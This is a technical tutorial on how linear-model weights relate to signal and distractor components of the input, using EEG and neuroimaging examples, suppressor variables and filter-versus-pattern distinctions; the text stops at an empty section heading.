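# Signal and distractor in linear models: what a weight vector does and does not show about the input

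## Linear models, signals and distractors

A linear model predicts a quantity by multiplying each input by a fixed weight and adding the results. With inputs x1 and x2 and weights w1 and w2, the output is y = w1·x1 + w2·x2, or y = w·x for short, plus a constant that drops out once every quantity has an average of zero. Linear regression has this form, as do many classifiers, which compare the weighted sum with a threshold. The size of a weight can be a badly misleading guide to whether its input matters, even with only two inputs. People often use it as one because each input has a single weight, so they take a large weight to mark an input that matters and a weight near zero to mark one that could be removed.

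Let t be the target, the quantity the model should predict, and let e be a disturbance unrelated to t. One sensor records their sum, x1 = t + e. A second sensor records only the disturbance, x2 = e. Subtracting the second reading from the first gives t exactly. For t = 1, the readings are 3 and 2 when e = 2, and −2 and −3 when e = −3, and the difference is 1 in both cases. The best linear model therefore has the weights w = (1, −1).

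x2 contains nothing about t, so a person who saw only x2 could do no better than guess. But its weight is as strong as that of x1, so anyone who read the weights as a map of where the target is present would wrongly conclude that x2 contains as much of it as x1 does, with the sign reversed. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the same example with a heartbeat as the disturbance. They infer from the two nonzero weights only that the signal is present in at least one of the channels.

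### Variance, covariance and least squares

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. Suppose that t and e are independent and both average zero, with Var(t) = 1 and Var(e) = 4, so the disturbance's typical deviation from zero is twice the target's. Variances of independent quantities add, so x1 has variance 5 and x2 has variance 4.

Covariance measures how two quantities vary together. It is the average product of their deviations from their means. The two sensors share only e, and their covariance is 4. The covariance matrix Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), with the variances on the diagonal and the covariance off it. The covariance with the target is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The correlation of x1 with x2 (0.89) is about twice its correlation with the target (0.45).

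A least-squares fit picks the weights that minimize the average squared difference between y and t. For weights (p, q), the output is p·t + (p + q)·e, and the average squared error is (p − 1)² + 4(p + q)². A model that always outputs zero has an error of 1. Using x1 unscaled, with weights (1, 0), raises the error to 4. Scaling x1 to a fifth of its size, with weights (0.2, 0), gives an error of 0.8, the lowest possible without x2. The weights (1, −1) reduce the error to zero. The sensor x2 therefore removes all the remaining error, although it carries no information about t on its own. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

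### Signal, distractor, filter and pattern

Haufe and colleagues, and the machine learning researchers who followed them, split the input into two parts, signal and distractor, and distinguish both from the model's weights. Their terms apply to the running example as follows.

| Term | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The part of the input that varies with the target, s = a t | a = (1, 0), so s = (t, 0) |
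| Distractor | A structured part of the input that carries no information about the target, d = b e | b = (1, 1), so d = (e, e) |
| Filter | The weight vector w, seen as the recipe for extracting the output from the input | w = (1, −1) |
| Activation pattern | The vector of how strongly, and with what sign, each input feature varies with the extracted quantity | (1, 0) |

The input is the sum x = s + d of a signal s = ta and a distractor d = eb. The directions a and b are fixed for the whole data set, while t and e change from one observation to the next. An exact filter has to pass the signal at full strength, w·a = 1, and block the distractor, w·b = 0. The weights (1, −1) meet both conditions. The pattern is each feature's covariance with the output, divided by the output's variance, so it depends on the data as well as the weights. Here its second entry is 0, while the filter's second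 weight is a misleading −1.

Whether something is a distractor depends on which quantity one wants to recover. Haufe and colleagues use "noise" for everything outside the study at hand, including the activity of other, healthy brain processes. If the target in the running example is e instead of t, the signal direction is (1, 1) and t is the distractor. The exact filter for e is (0, 1), since x2 records e without any t. The input x1 then gets a weight of zero even though it contains e at full strength. Ranking inputs by weight can therefore place an input that lacks the signal too high and one that contains it too low.

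The terms "signal" and "distractor" are also used outside the study of brain recordings. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies the same decomposition to the internal representations of image-recognition networks. The signal direction carries information about whether a representation belongs to a concept, and the distractor direction carries unrelated variation.

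### Why a filter can cancel a distractor but not isotropic noise

Subtraction works on e because e has a direction. Whatever the size of the disturbance at a given moment, it shifts both sensors by the same amount, so one reading shows how much to subtract from the other. Isotropic noise cannot be subtracted this way because it disturbs every channel independently, with the same variance.

If we replace the shared disturbance with two independent ones, each of variance 4, then x1 = t + n1 and x2 = n2. The variances of the sensors are still 5 and 4, and only their covariance changes, from 4 to 0. The least-squares weights are now (0.2, 0), and the error is 0.8. x2 gets no weight because its contribution in the original example depended entirely on its covariance with x1.

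Isotropic noise with variance σ² in each channel adds σ²(w1² + w2²) to the variance of the output. This amount depends only on the length of the weight vector. Only zero weights would remove the noise entirely, and they would remove the signal too, so the best a filter can do is keep its weight vector short. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) point out that when there is no structured distractor, the shortest weight vector with w·a = 1 lies along the signal direction a. In that special case, reading the weights as a map of the signal does no harm. They add that Gaussian noise of this kind shrinks the weights, with the same effect as a penalty on large weights in training.

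Averaging still helps against such noise. *Recipes for the linear analysis of EEG* (Parra, Spence and colleagues, 2005) describes two neighbouring electrodes that record the same brain activity, each with its own independent noise. Weights of (1, 1) double the activity, which quadruples its power, while the power of the noise only doubles. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore doubles (a gain of 3 decibels), but the noise is not removed. In the paper's next example, one electrode records a mixture of two brain processes and another records only the interfering process. The weights (1, −1) then recover the wanted process completely.

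Real recordings contain both structured and unstructured noise. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) therefore models the data as the sum of a task-related signal, several structured noise components with their own directions, and unstructured Gaussian noise. The filter must be orthogonal to every structured component, as in w·b = 0. The Gaussian noise still reaches the output, so in practice y tracks t only imperfectly.

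### Two things that "signal" can mean

When y and t differ, "signal" can mean either the part of the input that varies with the target or the part that varies with the model's output. Someone asking what a given model has responded to wants to see the second.

When a model is bad, its activation pattern can differ clearly from the part of the input that varies with the target. Suppose the model in the running example has weights (1, 0), so that y = x1 = t + e. The part of the input that varies with the target is still (t, 0). But the output has a covariance of 5 with x1 and 4 with x2, and a variance of 5, so its activation pattern is (1, 0.8). The second sensor has a large value in the pattern, although it has no weight in the model and no information about the target. The pattern describes the output correctly, because y is mostly disturbance and x2 varies with that disturbance, but it is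 wrong as a description of where t is present.

Haufe and colleagues write that noise left in the extracted quantity will make noise-related channels show up in the pattern too, and they suggest that researchers check how accurately a model decodes its target before interpreting its pattern. The two signals are the same part of the input only when the model extracts the target perfectly, but their directions can agree under weaker conditions. Haufe and colleagues show that, for an ordinary least-squares fit to all the features, the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with the target, even if the predictions are poor. The weights (1, 0) are not such a fit, and the result is also not strictly guaranteed for models trained with a penalty on the weights or with a different measure of error.

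The literature doesn't always separate two meanings of "signal". Kindermans and colleagues (2017) first define it as the part of the input that contains information about y, and later as the component of the data that caused the network's activations. They can switch between these definitions because they use y for both the quantity that generated the data and the model's output, which are equal in their toy example. *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) uses these patterns to interpret models that predict bone strength. It defines the pattern more strictly, by covariance with the fitted score, and warns that this covariance is not a causal effect.

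### Forward and backward models

The filter and the pattern come from two ways of modelling the same data. A forward model expresses the input as produced by underlying factors plus noise. For example, x = a t + b e is a forward model whose parameters are the directions a and b. A backward model computes the factors from the input, as y = w·x does. Classifiers and regressions that predict a target from measurements are backward models. Machine-learning researchers make roughly the same distinction between generative and discriminative models, as do neuroscientists between encoding and decoding when the target is known.

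*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), which deals with concepts inside neural networks, describes the pattern as the best linear prediction of the network's activation from the concept, and the filter as the best linear prediction of the concept from the activation. In the running example, the best prediction of the sensors from t is t for x1 and zero for x2, so the pattern is (1, 0). The best prediction of t from the sensors is x1 − x2, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern predicts each sensor separately, so the coefficient for one sensor doesn't depend on how the other behaves. The filter combines the sensors, so each weight depends on what the other sensor can cancel.

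Haufe and colleagues argue that a channel in a forward model gets a significant nonzero parameter only if its activity is related to the process under study, whereas a channel in a backward model may get one even if its activity is statistically independent of that process. They also note that whether an equation counts as a forward model depends on which variables the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. In optogenetics, for example, experimenters control brain activity with light and observe the animal's behaviour, so brain activity takes the role of the target and the forward model is a model of the behaviour.

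### The surgeon and the interface

The problem became prominent in brain imaging partly for physical reasons. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at electrodes on the scalp. Because the tissue of the head conducts electricity, each source in the brain reaches many electrodes, and each electrode records a sum of many sources. A linear forward model is therefore a fair description of how EEG data arise, as well as a statistical convenience. Eye blinks, heartbeats and brain rhythms unrelated to the task also spread across many electrodes. For many years researchers mostly related each channel to the task separately. Methods that combine channels can cancel these disturbances and so detect weaker signals. But they also return a weight for every channel, and it is tempting to plot those weights on a picture of the head.

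Haufe and colleagues describe two possible uses of such an analysis. A surgeon has to know where a brain function is located to cut without damaging it. A brain-computer interface, which lets a paralysed patient communicate through recorded brain activity, requires an accurate reading of the patient's mental state but no map of where the function is located. The filter is suited to the interface, but a surgeon who relied on it could both cut tissue that the function depends on and spare tissue that is unrelated to it.

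*Single-Trial Analysis and Classification of ERP Components*, a tutorial on EEG classification by Blankertz, Lemm and colleagues, describes a simulation with signals at two electrodes, FCz and CPz, that both helped to tell two conditions apart. A linear classifier using these signals made 15% errors. The researchers then added a disturbance that imitated the alpha rhythm, a strong oscillation from the visual areas at the back of the head, and let it spread into both electrodes. Errors rose to 37%. When they also gave the classifier the electrode Oz, which sits over the source of the disturbance and can't distinguish the conditions by itself, errors fell to 16%. An interface designer would therefore want to include Oz, but a surgeon trying to locate the function that differs between the conditions might see its weight and wrongly look at the back of the head.

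The remedy came from the same field. In *Linear Spatial Integration for Single-Trial Detection in Encephalography*, Parra, Alvino and colleagues (2002) trained a classifier on brain recordings, then regressed every sensor on its output instead of plotting its weights. They called the result a sensor projection and cautioned that it shows all activity correlated with the output, whatever its origin. *Recipes for the linear analysis of EEG* followed in 2005. Haufe and colleagues (*NeuroImage*, 2014) generalized the practice by showing that every linear backward model has exactly one corresponding forward model, provided that the noise in the forward model is uncorrelated with the extracted factors. Kindermans and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in 2016 and 2017.

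*Recipes for the linear analysis of EEG* (2005) gives a two-channel example with the direction vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the weights (1, −1), which subtract the second channel from the first. The disturbance in that example is a second brain process. Haufe and colleagues use essentially the same two channels with a heartbeat as the disturbance. Kindermans and colleagues (2017) use a random number instead and write the example with the same direction vectors as the 2005 paper. The 2005 paper presents the subtraction as a good way to recover a source, while the later two papers use it as a warning about what the weights mean.

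## Why the weights depend on the distractor

With two sensors and one shared disturbance, we can find the right weights by inspection. Real recordings have many channels and noise that cancels only partly, so finding the best weights takes a formula. We write the input as x = a t + n, where a is still the signal direction and n combines the structured distractors with each channel's independent noise. Let Σn be the covariance matrix of n. We assume that t and n are uncorrelated and have mean zero, and that Var(t) = 1.

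### The best filter for given noise

A weight vector w turns this input into the output (w·a) t + w·n. Its average squared distance from t has two parts:

(w·a − 1)² + wᵀ Σn w

The first part is the cost of passing the signal at the wrong strength. The second is the variance of the noise that reaches the output (wᵀ is w written as a row). At the minimum, a small change in any weight leaves the error unchanged to first order, which gives the condition

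Σn w = (1 − w·a) a

The bracket is a single number, so Σn w must point along a. Multiplying both sides by the inverse matrix Σn⁻¹ gives the filter:

w = k Σn⁻¹ a, with k = 1 / (1 + aᵀ Σn⁻¹ a)

The number k sets only the length of w. The direction of w comes from Σn⁻¹ a, so it depends on the noise as well as the signal. Haufe and colleagues write the least-squares filter as Σ⁻¹ times the covariance of the input with the target, where Σ is the covariance of the whole input. This version is easier to use because it doesn't require knowing which part of the data is noise. The two versions agree because the signal adds only a term along a to Σ, and this term changes the length of w but not its direction.

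If the noise is isotropic with variance σ², multiplying by Σn⁻¹ is the same as dividing by σ², so w points along a. For σ² = 4 and a = (1, 0), k is 0.8 and the weights are (0.2, 0), as in the earlier example with independent noise.

If the channels have independent noise of different sizes, each weight is proportional to that channel's signal strength divided by its noise variance. Two channels with equal signal strength but noise variances of 1 and 4 get weights in the ratio 4 to 1. Someone who read these weights as a map of the signal would get the right channels and signs but the wrong proportions.

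Correlated noise does more damage. Take the running example and give each sensor some independent noise of variance 1 on top of the shared disturbance, so that Σn has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). This noise has two independent components. One moves both sensors together, along (1, 1), and has variance 9. The other moves them apart, along (1, −1), and has variance 1. The signal direction (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), and multiplying by Σn⁻¹ divides each half by its own variance:

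½ (1, 1) / 9 + ½ (1, −1) / 1 = (5/9, −4/9)

Most of the noisy component disappears, and the quiet one keeps its full size. After scaling by k, the weights are about (0.36, −0.29), so the weight on x2 is −0.8 times the weight on x1. As the independent noise approaches zero, this ratio approaches −1, as in the exact filter of the running example. The formula cannot be used when the independent noise is exactly zero, because a matrix with no noise in one direction has no inverse. If the variance of the independent noise grows to 36, the ratio is only −0.1, and the filter points almost in the signal direction.

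The filter also keeps the signal direction if the signal lies exactly along one of the noise's independent components. Here, a signal along (1, 1) does, so dividing it by 9 shortens it without changing its direction. If the signal doesn't lie along one of these components, the unequal variances turn w away from a.

Haufe and colleagues describe the filter as a compromise between amplifying the signal and suppressing the noise. If the filter only had to amplify the signal, the best choice would be the signal's own pattern. To suppress the noise, the filter must be as nearly perpendicular as possible to the strongest disturbances. Each weight serves both tasks, and its value doesn't show how much of it is due to each.

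### Turning the distractor while the signal stays fixed

Without independent noise, the two conditions for an exact filter determine the weights. With a = (1, 0), the condition w·a = 1 sets the first weight to 1, and w·b = 0 then sets the second to −b1/b2. In the following table, the signal stays the same and only the distractor's direction changes.

| Distractor direction b | Readings | Exact filter w |
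|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x1 = t + e, x2 = e | (1, −1) |
| (1, 2) | x1 = t + e, x2 = 2e | (1, −1/2) |
| (2, 1) | x1 = t + 2e, x2 = e | (1, −2) |
| (1, −1) | x1 = t + e, x2 = −e | (1, 1) |

The sensor x2 never contains any signal, but its weight changes from −2 to 1 when b changes from (2, 1) to (1, −1). In the first case, the weight is twice as large in magnitude as the weight on x1, the only sensor that records the target. In the second case, the two weights are identical, and a reader who took them for a map of the signal would think both sensors were equally good. Counterintuitively, the weight on x2 is larger in magnitude when x2 records the disturbance more faintly, because the model must amplify x2 more before subtracting it. For b = (1, 0.1), the weight on x2 is −10.

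Channels can also be time intervals. Haufe and colleagues describe a classifier that uses brain activity measured before and after the time a stimulus would arrive to detect whether the person received one. The earlier level of activity carries over into the later measurement, so the difference between the two is far more informative than the later measurement alone. The classifier may therefore give a large weight to the interval before the stimulus, even though the brain had nothing to respond to yet.

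### Changing the signal while the distractor stays fixed

Kindermans and colleagues conclude from the two-sensor example that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weight vector. They even claim that if the signal direction changes, changing the sign and length of w can compensate for it, while the direction of w stays the same.

In two dimensions, with one distractor that the filter cancels completely, this is correct. The condition w·b = 0 leaves only one line for w to lie on. With b = (1, 1), every exact filter is a multiple of (1, −1). Moving the signal from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) doubles the weights to (2, −2), and moving it to (0, 1) reverses them to (−1, 1). (If the signal lies along the distractor, no exact filter exists.)

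The claim fails with three channels. Let the third channel be free of the distractor, so that b = (1, 1, 0). If the signal is (1, 0, 0), the third channel doesn't help, and the shortest exact filter is (1, −1, 0). Now suppose the third channel also records the signal, so that a = (1, 0, 1). Cancelling the distractor still requires the first two weights to be equal and opposite, so the filter has the form (p, −p, q), and passing the signal at full strength requires p + q = 1. The old filter still meets both conditions, as does (0, 0, 1), which reads only the third channel. The shortest filter that meets them is (1/3, −1/3, 2/3). Its squared length is 2/3, against 2 for the old filter, so it lets through only a third as much isotropic noise. With a little independent noise in every channel, least squares therefore gives a filter close to this one. The direction of w has turned by about 55 degrees,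 although the distractor is unchanged.

The distractors fix the direction of the filter only if there are enough of them. Each fully cancelled distractor removes one dimension of choice, and the condition w·a = 1 removes one more, so with 64 channels and five such distractors the exact filters still form a 58-dimensional space. The signal then matters a great deal, because the shortest exact filter points along the part of a that is perpendicular to all the distractors. I think the weaker statement by Kindermans and colleagues, that the weights alone cannot show where the signal is, still holds, because the filter depends on both the signal and the distractors.

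### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the same formula to sort observations into two classes. It models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and a shared covariance matrix. The weights are the inverse of that matrix times the difference between the two means, and an observation's class depends on whether w·x is above or below a threshold. If the data have this form, no classifier makes fewer errors on average. With class labels t = 1 and t = −1, the means are a and −a and the covariance within each class is the noise covariance Σn, so the LDA weights again point along Σn⁻¹ a. Haufe and colleagues show that least squares with suitably coded labels gives the same weights.

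Their second example uses LDA on two channels. The classes might be imagined movements of the left and right hands. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the means differ only in x1. The covariance matrix within each class has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15), and its inverse is proportional to the matrix with rows (0.15, 0.30) and (0.30, 1.02). Multiplying this matrix by the difference between the means, (3, 0), gives weights proportional to (0.45, 0.90), or (1, 2). So x2, which doesn't distinguish the classes, gets twice the weight of x1.

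When the noise in x2 rises by 1, the noise in x1 falls by 2 on average (−0.30 divided by 0.15). Adding twice x2 to x1 therefore removes the part of the noise in x1 that is predictable from x2. The noise variance drops from 1.02 to 0.42, while the class means stay at 1.5 and −1.5. For classes of equal size with these distributions, the error rate falls from about 7% to about 1%. In the data that Haufe and colleagues simulated, the correlation with the class label is 0.83 for x1 alone, 0.04 for x2 alone (the true value is zero), and 0.92 for the LDA output.

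Haufe and colleagues chose the covariance matrix to produce this weight vector, so the example shows that such weights are possible but not how common they are. It also shows that a suppressor's weight need not be negative or smaller than the signal channel's. The activation pattern for the same model is proportional to (1, 0).

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the general case for two features when only the first contains signal. (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence.) If the noise has standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c, the best classifier has

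w2 / w1 = −c · s1 / s2

In the example from Haufe and colleagues, c is about −0.77 and s1/s2 about 2.6, which gives the ratio of 2. Units explain only part of the large weight on the uninformative channel. The factor s1/s2 depends on the units but c does not, so rescaling x2 until both channels have equally strong noise would only reduce its weight to 0.77 times that of x1. When two channels share a disturbance completely, as in the table above, c is 1 or −1, so the two weights are equal in size after rescaling to equal noise.

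Another possible remedy is to decorrelate the inputs before training, which is called whitening. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests several whitening methods on the same two-feature problem, with a noise correlation of 0.8 and equal variances. Only partial regression removes the suppressor's influence from the optimal decision.

### False presence, false absence and the wrong sign

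In the errors so far, a channel without signal has mostly received a substantial weight. The opposite errors, in which a channel with signal gets a zero or negative weight, need no special construction. If both noise variances stay at 1 and the noise correlation at 0.8, and x2 records the signal r times as strongly as x1, then a = (1, r) and the formula for w gives weights proportional to (1 − 0.8r, r − 0.8). The second weight is negative when r is below the noise correlation of 0.8, zero when r equals it, and positive when r is above it.

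| Signal direction a | Correlation of x2 with the target | Weights, scaled so that w1 = 1 | What the weight on x2 suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | (1, −0.8) | False presence: signal where there is none |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.45 | (1, −0.5) | Wrong sign: a negative relation to the target |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.62 | (1, 0) | False absence: no signal |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | (1, 1) | Signal in both channels, correctly |

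The noise is the same in every row, and only the last row represents the signal accurately. The table also shows that the direction of w can change with the signal, even in two dimensions, when the noise doesn't cancel completely.

In the second row, x2 rises with the target, but the model still subtracts it. Subtracting half of x2 from x1 removes a quarter of the signal's amplitude but lowers the noise variance from 1 to 0.45, so the ratio of signal power to noise power rises from 1 to 1.25. Adding half of x2 instead would strengthen the signal but raise the noise variance to 2.05, and the ratio would fall to 0.76. A negative weight therefore doesn't mean that a channel's activity falls when the target rises.

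In the third row, x2 has a fairly strong correlation with the target but a weight of exactly zero. With this signal, x2 equals 0.8 times x1 plus independent noise, so it adds no information about the target once x1 is known, although it would be quite useful if x1 were missing. The discrepancies can be worse with more channels. Haufe and colleagues note that it is easy to construct filters that give zero weight to most of the relevant channels.

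In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) use causal diagrams to show the same two errors of presence and absence, without assuming that the model is linear. Suppose that a stimulus affects brain feature X1, and that X1 also responds to another feature, X2, which the stimulus doesn't affect. X2 then helps to decode the stimulus because it accounts for some of the variation in X1 that the stimulus didn't cause. Suppose instead that the stimulus affects X1, and X1 in turn affects X2. X2 is then an effect of the stimulus, but it doesn't improve a decoder that already has X1. This case has the same structure as the third row of the table.

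The same difficulties arise in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, write that a weight reflects a predictor's contribution in the context of the rest of the model, not its predictive power on its own. They add that a penalty on the weights can also make an informative voxel look uninformative. If two voxels are equally informative, the penalty may lead the fitting procedure to pick one more or less arbitrarily and give the other a weight of zero.

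They also extend the warning to encoding models, which predict brain activity from properties of the stimulus. Suppose a voxel responds only to faces, and the model describes each image by many properties but not by whether it contains a face. Properties of the setting that tend to accompany faces may then get large weights, although the voxel doesn't respond to them. The advice to use a forward model therefore needs qualifying, because relating each channel to a single target avoids the problem, but with several correlated predictors the weights again depend on one another.

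### What a nonzero weight does show

The formula w = k Σn⁻¹ a shows why Haufe and colleagues infer from nonzero weights only that at least one channel contains the signal. If no channel contained signal, a would be zero and so would every weight. But Σn⁻¹ mixes the channels, so one channel's nonzero weight may come entirely from signal in another.

If the best filter gives a channel a nonzero weight, then either the channel contains signal or, with the remaining channels taken into account, its noise helps to predict the noise of a channel that does. Both may be true. If the weight is exactly zero, dropping the channel loses no accuracy as long as all the other channels stay. The channel may still contain signal, and dropping two small-weight channels together may reduce accuracy.

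Weichwald and colleagues call a feature relevant to an encoding model if it depends on the experimental condition when taken by itself, and relevant to a decoding model if it depends on the condition given all the other features. In the running example, x2 is relevant only to a decoding model, because it is independent of t by itself but determines t once x1 is known. A nonzero weight in the best linear filter is evidence that a feature depends on the condition given the other features. A zero weight rules out this dependence only under further assumptions, such as jointly Gaussian variables, because a linear model can miss nonlinear dependence.

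The discussion so far concerns the best possible filter, which a fit to limited data only approximates. Such a fit will give nonzero weights to almost every channel, even if the target is unrelated to all of them. Inferring that some channel contains signal therefore also requires that the model predict the target in data it was not trained on. Kriegeskorte and Douglas accordingly suggest interpreting a decoder's accuracy on such data rather than its weights. To locate the information, they suggest running the decoder separately on small regions of the brain. High accuracy in a region then shows that the region contains information about the target, though not which of its voxels do.

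## Why the filter and the output leave the signal undetermined

If a model predicts well on new data, its inputs must contain information about the target. Suppose we want to split one input into its signal and distractor, and we know the readings, the weights and the output. In the running example, these might be x = (3, 2), w = (1, −1) and y = 1. These numbers don't determine the split, even when the model is perfect and the readings are exact.

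### Three conditions that amount to one equation

Kindermans and colleagues start from an input x = s + d and assume that training has produced a filter that extracts the target well. Three conditions then hold:

w·x = y, w·s = y, w·d = 0

The first equation, w·x = y, contains only known quantities, so it does not constrain how the input x splits into signal s and distractor d. The second, w·s = y, requires the signal to produce the whole output. The third, w·d = 0, requires the distractor to contribute nothing, but it follows from the other two, since w·d = w·x − w·s = y − y = 0. The signal therefore has D unknown entries, one for each input feature, and only one equation to constrain them, so D − 1 entries are free. This means one free entry with two sensors and 63 with 64 EEG channels.

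Adding any vector v orthogonal to w (w·v = 0) to the signal and subtracting it from the distractor gives another solution. The two parts still sum to x, and all three conditions still hold. In the example, v can be any multiple of (1, 1), so every candidate signal has the form (1 + c, c), with the distractor (2 − c, 2 − c). These candidate signals are exactly the inputs for which the model's output would be 1, so we can't tell from the output which one is the signal in (3, 2).

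Kindermans and colleagues write the solutions as a family. Choose any vector u for which w·u is not zero, and set

s = u y / (w·u)

Multiplying by w gives w·s = (w·u) y / (w·u) = y, and the remainder d = x − s then gives w·d = 0. The length of u cancels, so only its direction matters. Only directions orthogonal to w are ruled out, because a signal along one of them would produce no output however strong it was. A random u therefore almost always works. For any input with a nonzero output, the family contains every possible solution, including the true signal and every wrong candidate, because each is itself a valid choice of u. Kindermans and colleagues therefore call estimating the signal from these conditions alone an ill-posed problem, here meaning that many different solutions meet the conditions.

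Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt (2018), in *Learning Explanations from Language Data*, build wrong solutions in another way, by adding m times the distractor to the true signal, which gives s + m d. If the true split of (3, 2) is (1, 0) + (2, 2), then m = 100 gives a "signal" of (201, 200) and a "distractor" of (−198, −198). The difference between the signal's two entries is still 1, so this absurd split passes. The paper shows that it also passes an extra test that Kindermans and colleagues introduced to rank such estimates.

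### One reading, three origins

Many of these splits could have come from a plausible physical set-up. The following table shows three such set-ups. In each, the disturbance affects both sensors equally, so b = (1, 1), and the target is t = 1.

| Signal direction a | Readings | Value of e when x = (3, 2) | Signal + distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | x1 = t + e, x2 = e | 2 | (1, 0) + (2, 2) |
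| (0, −1) | x1 = e, x2 = e − t | 3 | (0, −1) + (3, 3) |
| (0.5, −0.5) | x1 = e + t/2, x2 = e − t/2 | 2.5 | (0.5, −0.5) + (2.5, 2.5) |

In every row, w·a = 1 and w·b = 0, so (1, −1) is an exact filter and the output equals the target. But only x1 records the target in the first row, and only x2 records it in the second, with the sign reversed. In the third row, both sensors record it at half strength, with opposite signs. Because the weights and the output are the same in all three rows, a surgeon could not use them to determine which of two electrodes picks up a brain function.

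The third row also covers a case with no disturbance in the ordinary sense. Suppose x1 and x2 are the temperatures in two unconnected buildings, each measured as a deviation from its average. The target is their difference, x1 − x2, so the weights are (1, −1). If the two temperatures vary independently and by equal amounts, each contains information about the difference. The distractor is then the mean of the two readings, here 2.5 degrees, which can rise or fall without changing the difference.

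In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) make this point about linear models in general. The same weights that cancel noise when features are correlated would combine separate pieces of information about the target if the features were independent. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing the distribution of its training data or the process that generated that data.

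### Two ways of choosing without data

Someone with no further data could still pick one solution by adopting a signal estimator, a rule that takes an input and returns a guess at its signal part. Kindermans and colleagues discuss two estimators that are implicit in several popular methods for explaining neural networks. Both always meet the three conditions, but each is right only for certain kinds of data.

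The identity estimator treats the whole input as signal. For (3, 2) it returns (3, 2), with a distractor of zero. This is correct if the data contain no distractor, which in the running example means that e is zero and the readings are (t, 0).

If the signal has a fixed direction and there is no distractor, every input lies on a single line through the origin. The sensors are then perfectly redundant, and a model could predict the target from any one sensor that records it. So the identity estimator is correct only when there is no need to combine sensors.

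On other data, the identity estimator's results are hard to reconcile. The readings (3, 2) and (−2, −3) both have the output 1, but the estimator returns signals of opposite sign for them. Kindermans and colleagues (2016) write the implied signal direction as x / (w·x), which changes with the input. They conclude that the estimator assumes noise-free data in which every input direction is informative.

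The filter-based estimator assumes that the signal lies along the weight vector. Setting u = w in the family gives

s = w y / (w·w)

For (3, 2), the filter-based estimate is (0.5, −0.5), which is correct only for the third row of the table. In that row, the signal direction (0.5, −0.5) is orthogonal to the distractor direction (1, 1). Kindermans and colleagues show that the filter-based estimator agrees with the linear estimator they learn from data only if the distractors are orthogonal to the signal. This condition is also sufficient when there are two sensors and the filter cancels the distractor exactly.

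With more than two sensors, different weights can predict equally well. If a third sensor always reads zero, the weights (1, −1, 5) predict exactly as well as (1, −1, 0). With the first set of weights, the filter-based estimator would place most of the signal in the third sensor. A penalty on large weights would remove this particular error by pushing the third weight to zero.

Haufe and colleagues (2014) write instead that filter weights can be interpreted directly only if the individual channels are uncorrelated, which they say is hardly ever true of brain recordings. This condition is not strictly necessary. With Var(t) = 1 and Var(e) = 4, the two sensors in the third row have a correlation of 0.88, and the filter still points exactly along the signal.

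### Would more inputs settle it?

Collecting more inputs does not determine the signal. Each new input adds an equation, but it also adds D unknowns. If we assume that the signal has the same direction in every input, so that s = a y, the only unknowns are the D entries of a. But then every input with a nonzero output gives the same equation, w·a = 1, so more inputs do not narrow down the possible directions.

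We can see this by rewriting data from the first row of the table:

(t + e, e) = (1, 0) t + (1, 1) e = (0, −1) t + (1, 1) (e + t)

The two expressions on the right are equal for every t and e. Any data set that the first process could produce therefore also satisfies the three conditions with the second process's signal direction. The difference shows in the disturbance, which is now e + t and so rises with the target. With the variances above, their correlation is 0.45.

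A distractor is supposed to carry no information about the target, but the condition w·d = 0 doesn't guarantee this. The condition only requires the filter to remove the distractor from each input, and whether the distractor carries information depends on how it varies with the target across inputs. More inputs help determine the signal only if we also assume that the target and the distractor don't vary together.

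This is consistent with the result of Haufe and colleagues that each linear backward model has exactly one corresponding forward model, because that result relies on the extra assumption of uncorrelated noise. They also note that splitting data into factors and patterns is not unique without assumptions, and that different assumptions generally lead to different splits.

### Would a perfectly accurate model settle it?

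The filter in the table recovers the target without error in all three processes, so accuracy can't distinguish between them. Kindermans and colleagues point out that fitting a linear model to such data is a convex problem, so training converges to the optimal weights. The uncertainty is about which process generated the data, not about w, so better training wouldn't remove it.

Suppose a technician swaps the cables of the two sensors in the first process and reverses the polarity of both. The readings (3, 2) become (−2, −3), and their difference is still 1. The model's output and accuracy are unchanged. But x2 now records the target, with the sign reversed, and x1 records only the disturbance, so the first process has become the second.

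If the model is inaccurate, the three conditions may even exclude the true split. When each sensor in the running example also had independent noise of variance 1, the best weights were about (0.36, −0.29). At a moment when that noise happens to be zero and the readings are (3, 2), the output is 0.5. The true signal (1, 0) contributes about 0.36 of this and the distractor (2, 2) about 0.14. The true split therefore violates both w·s = y and w·d = 0, so no choice of u in the family will return it.

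*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* discusses the same error for image-recognition networks. Its method uses filters to measure how strongly a concept is present, without estimating the distractors. Subtracting the average removes any constant offset, but an error that depends on the distractors remains if a filter is not orthogonal to them. The paper adds that training may push the filters towards orthogonality and so reduce the error.

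### Would the smallest solution settle it?

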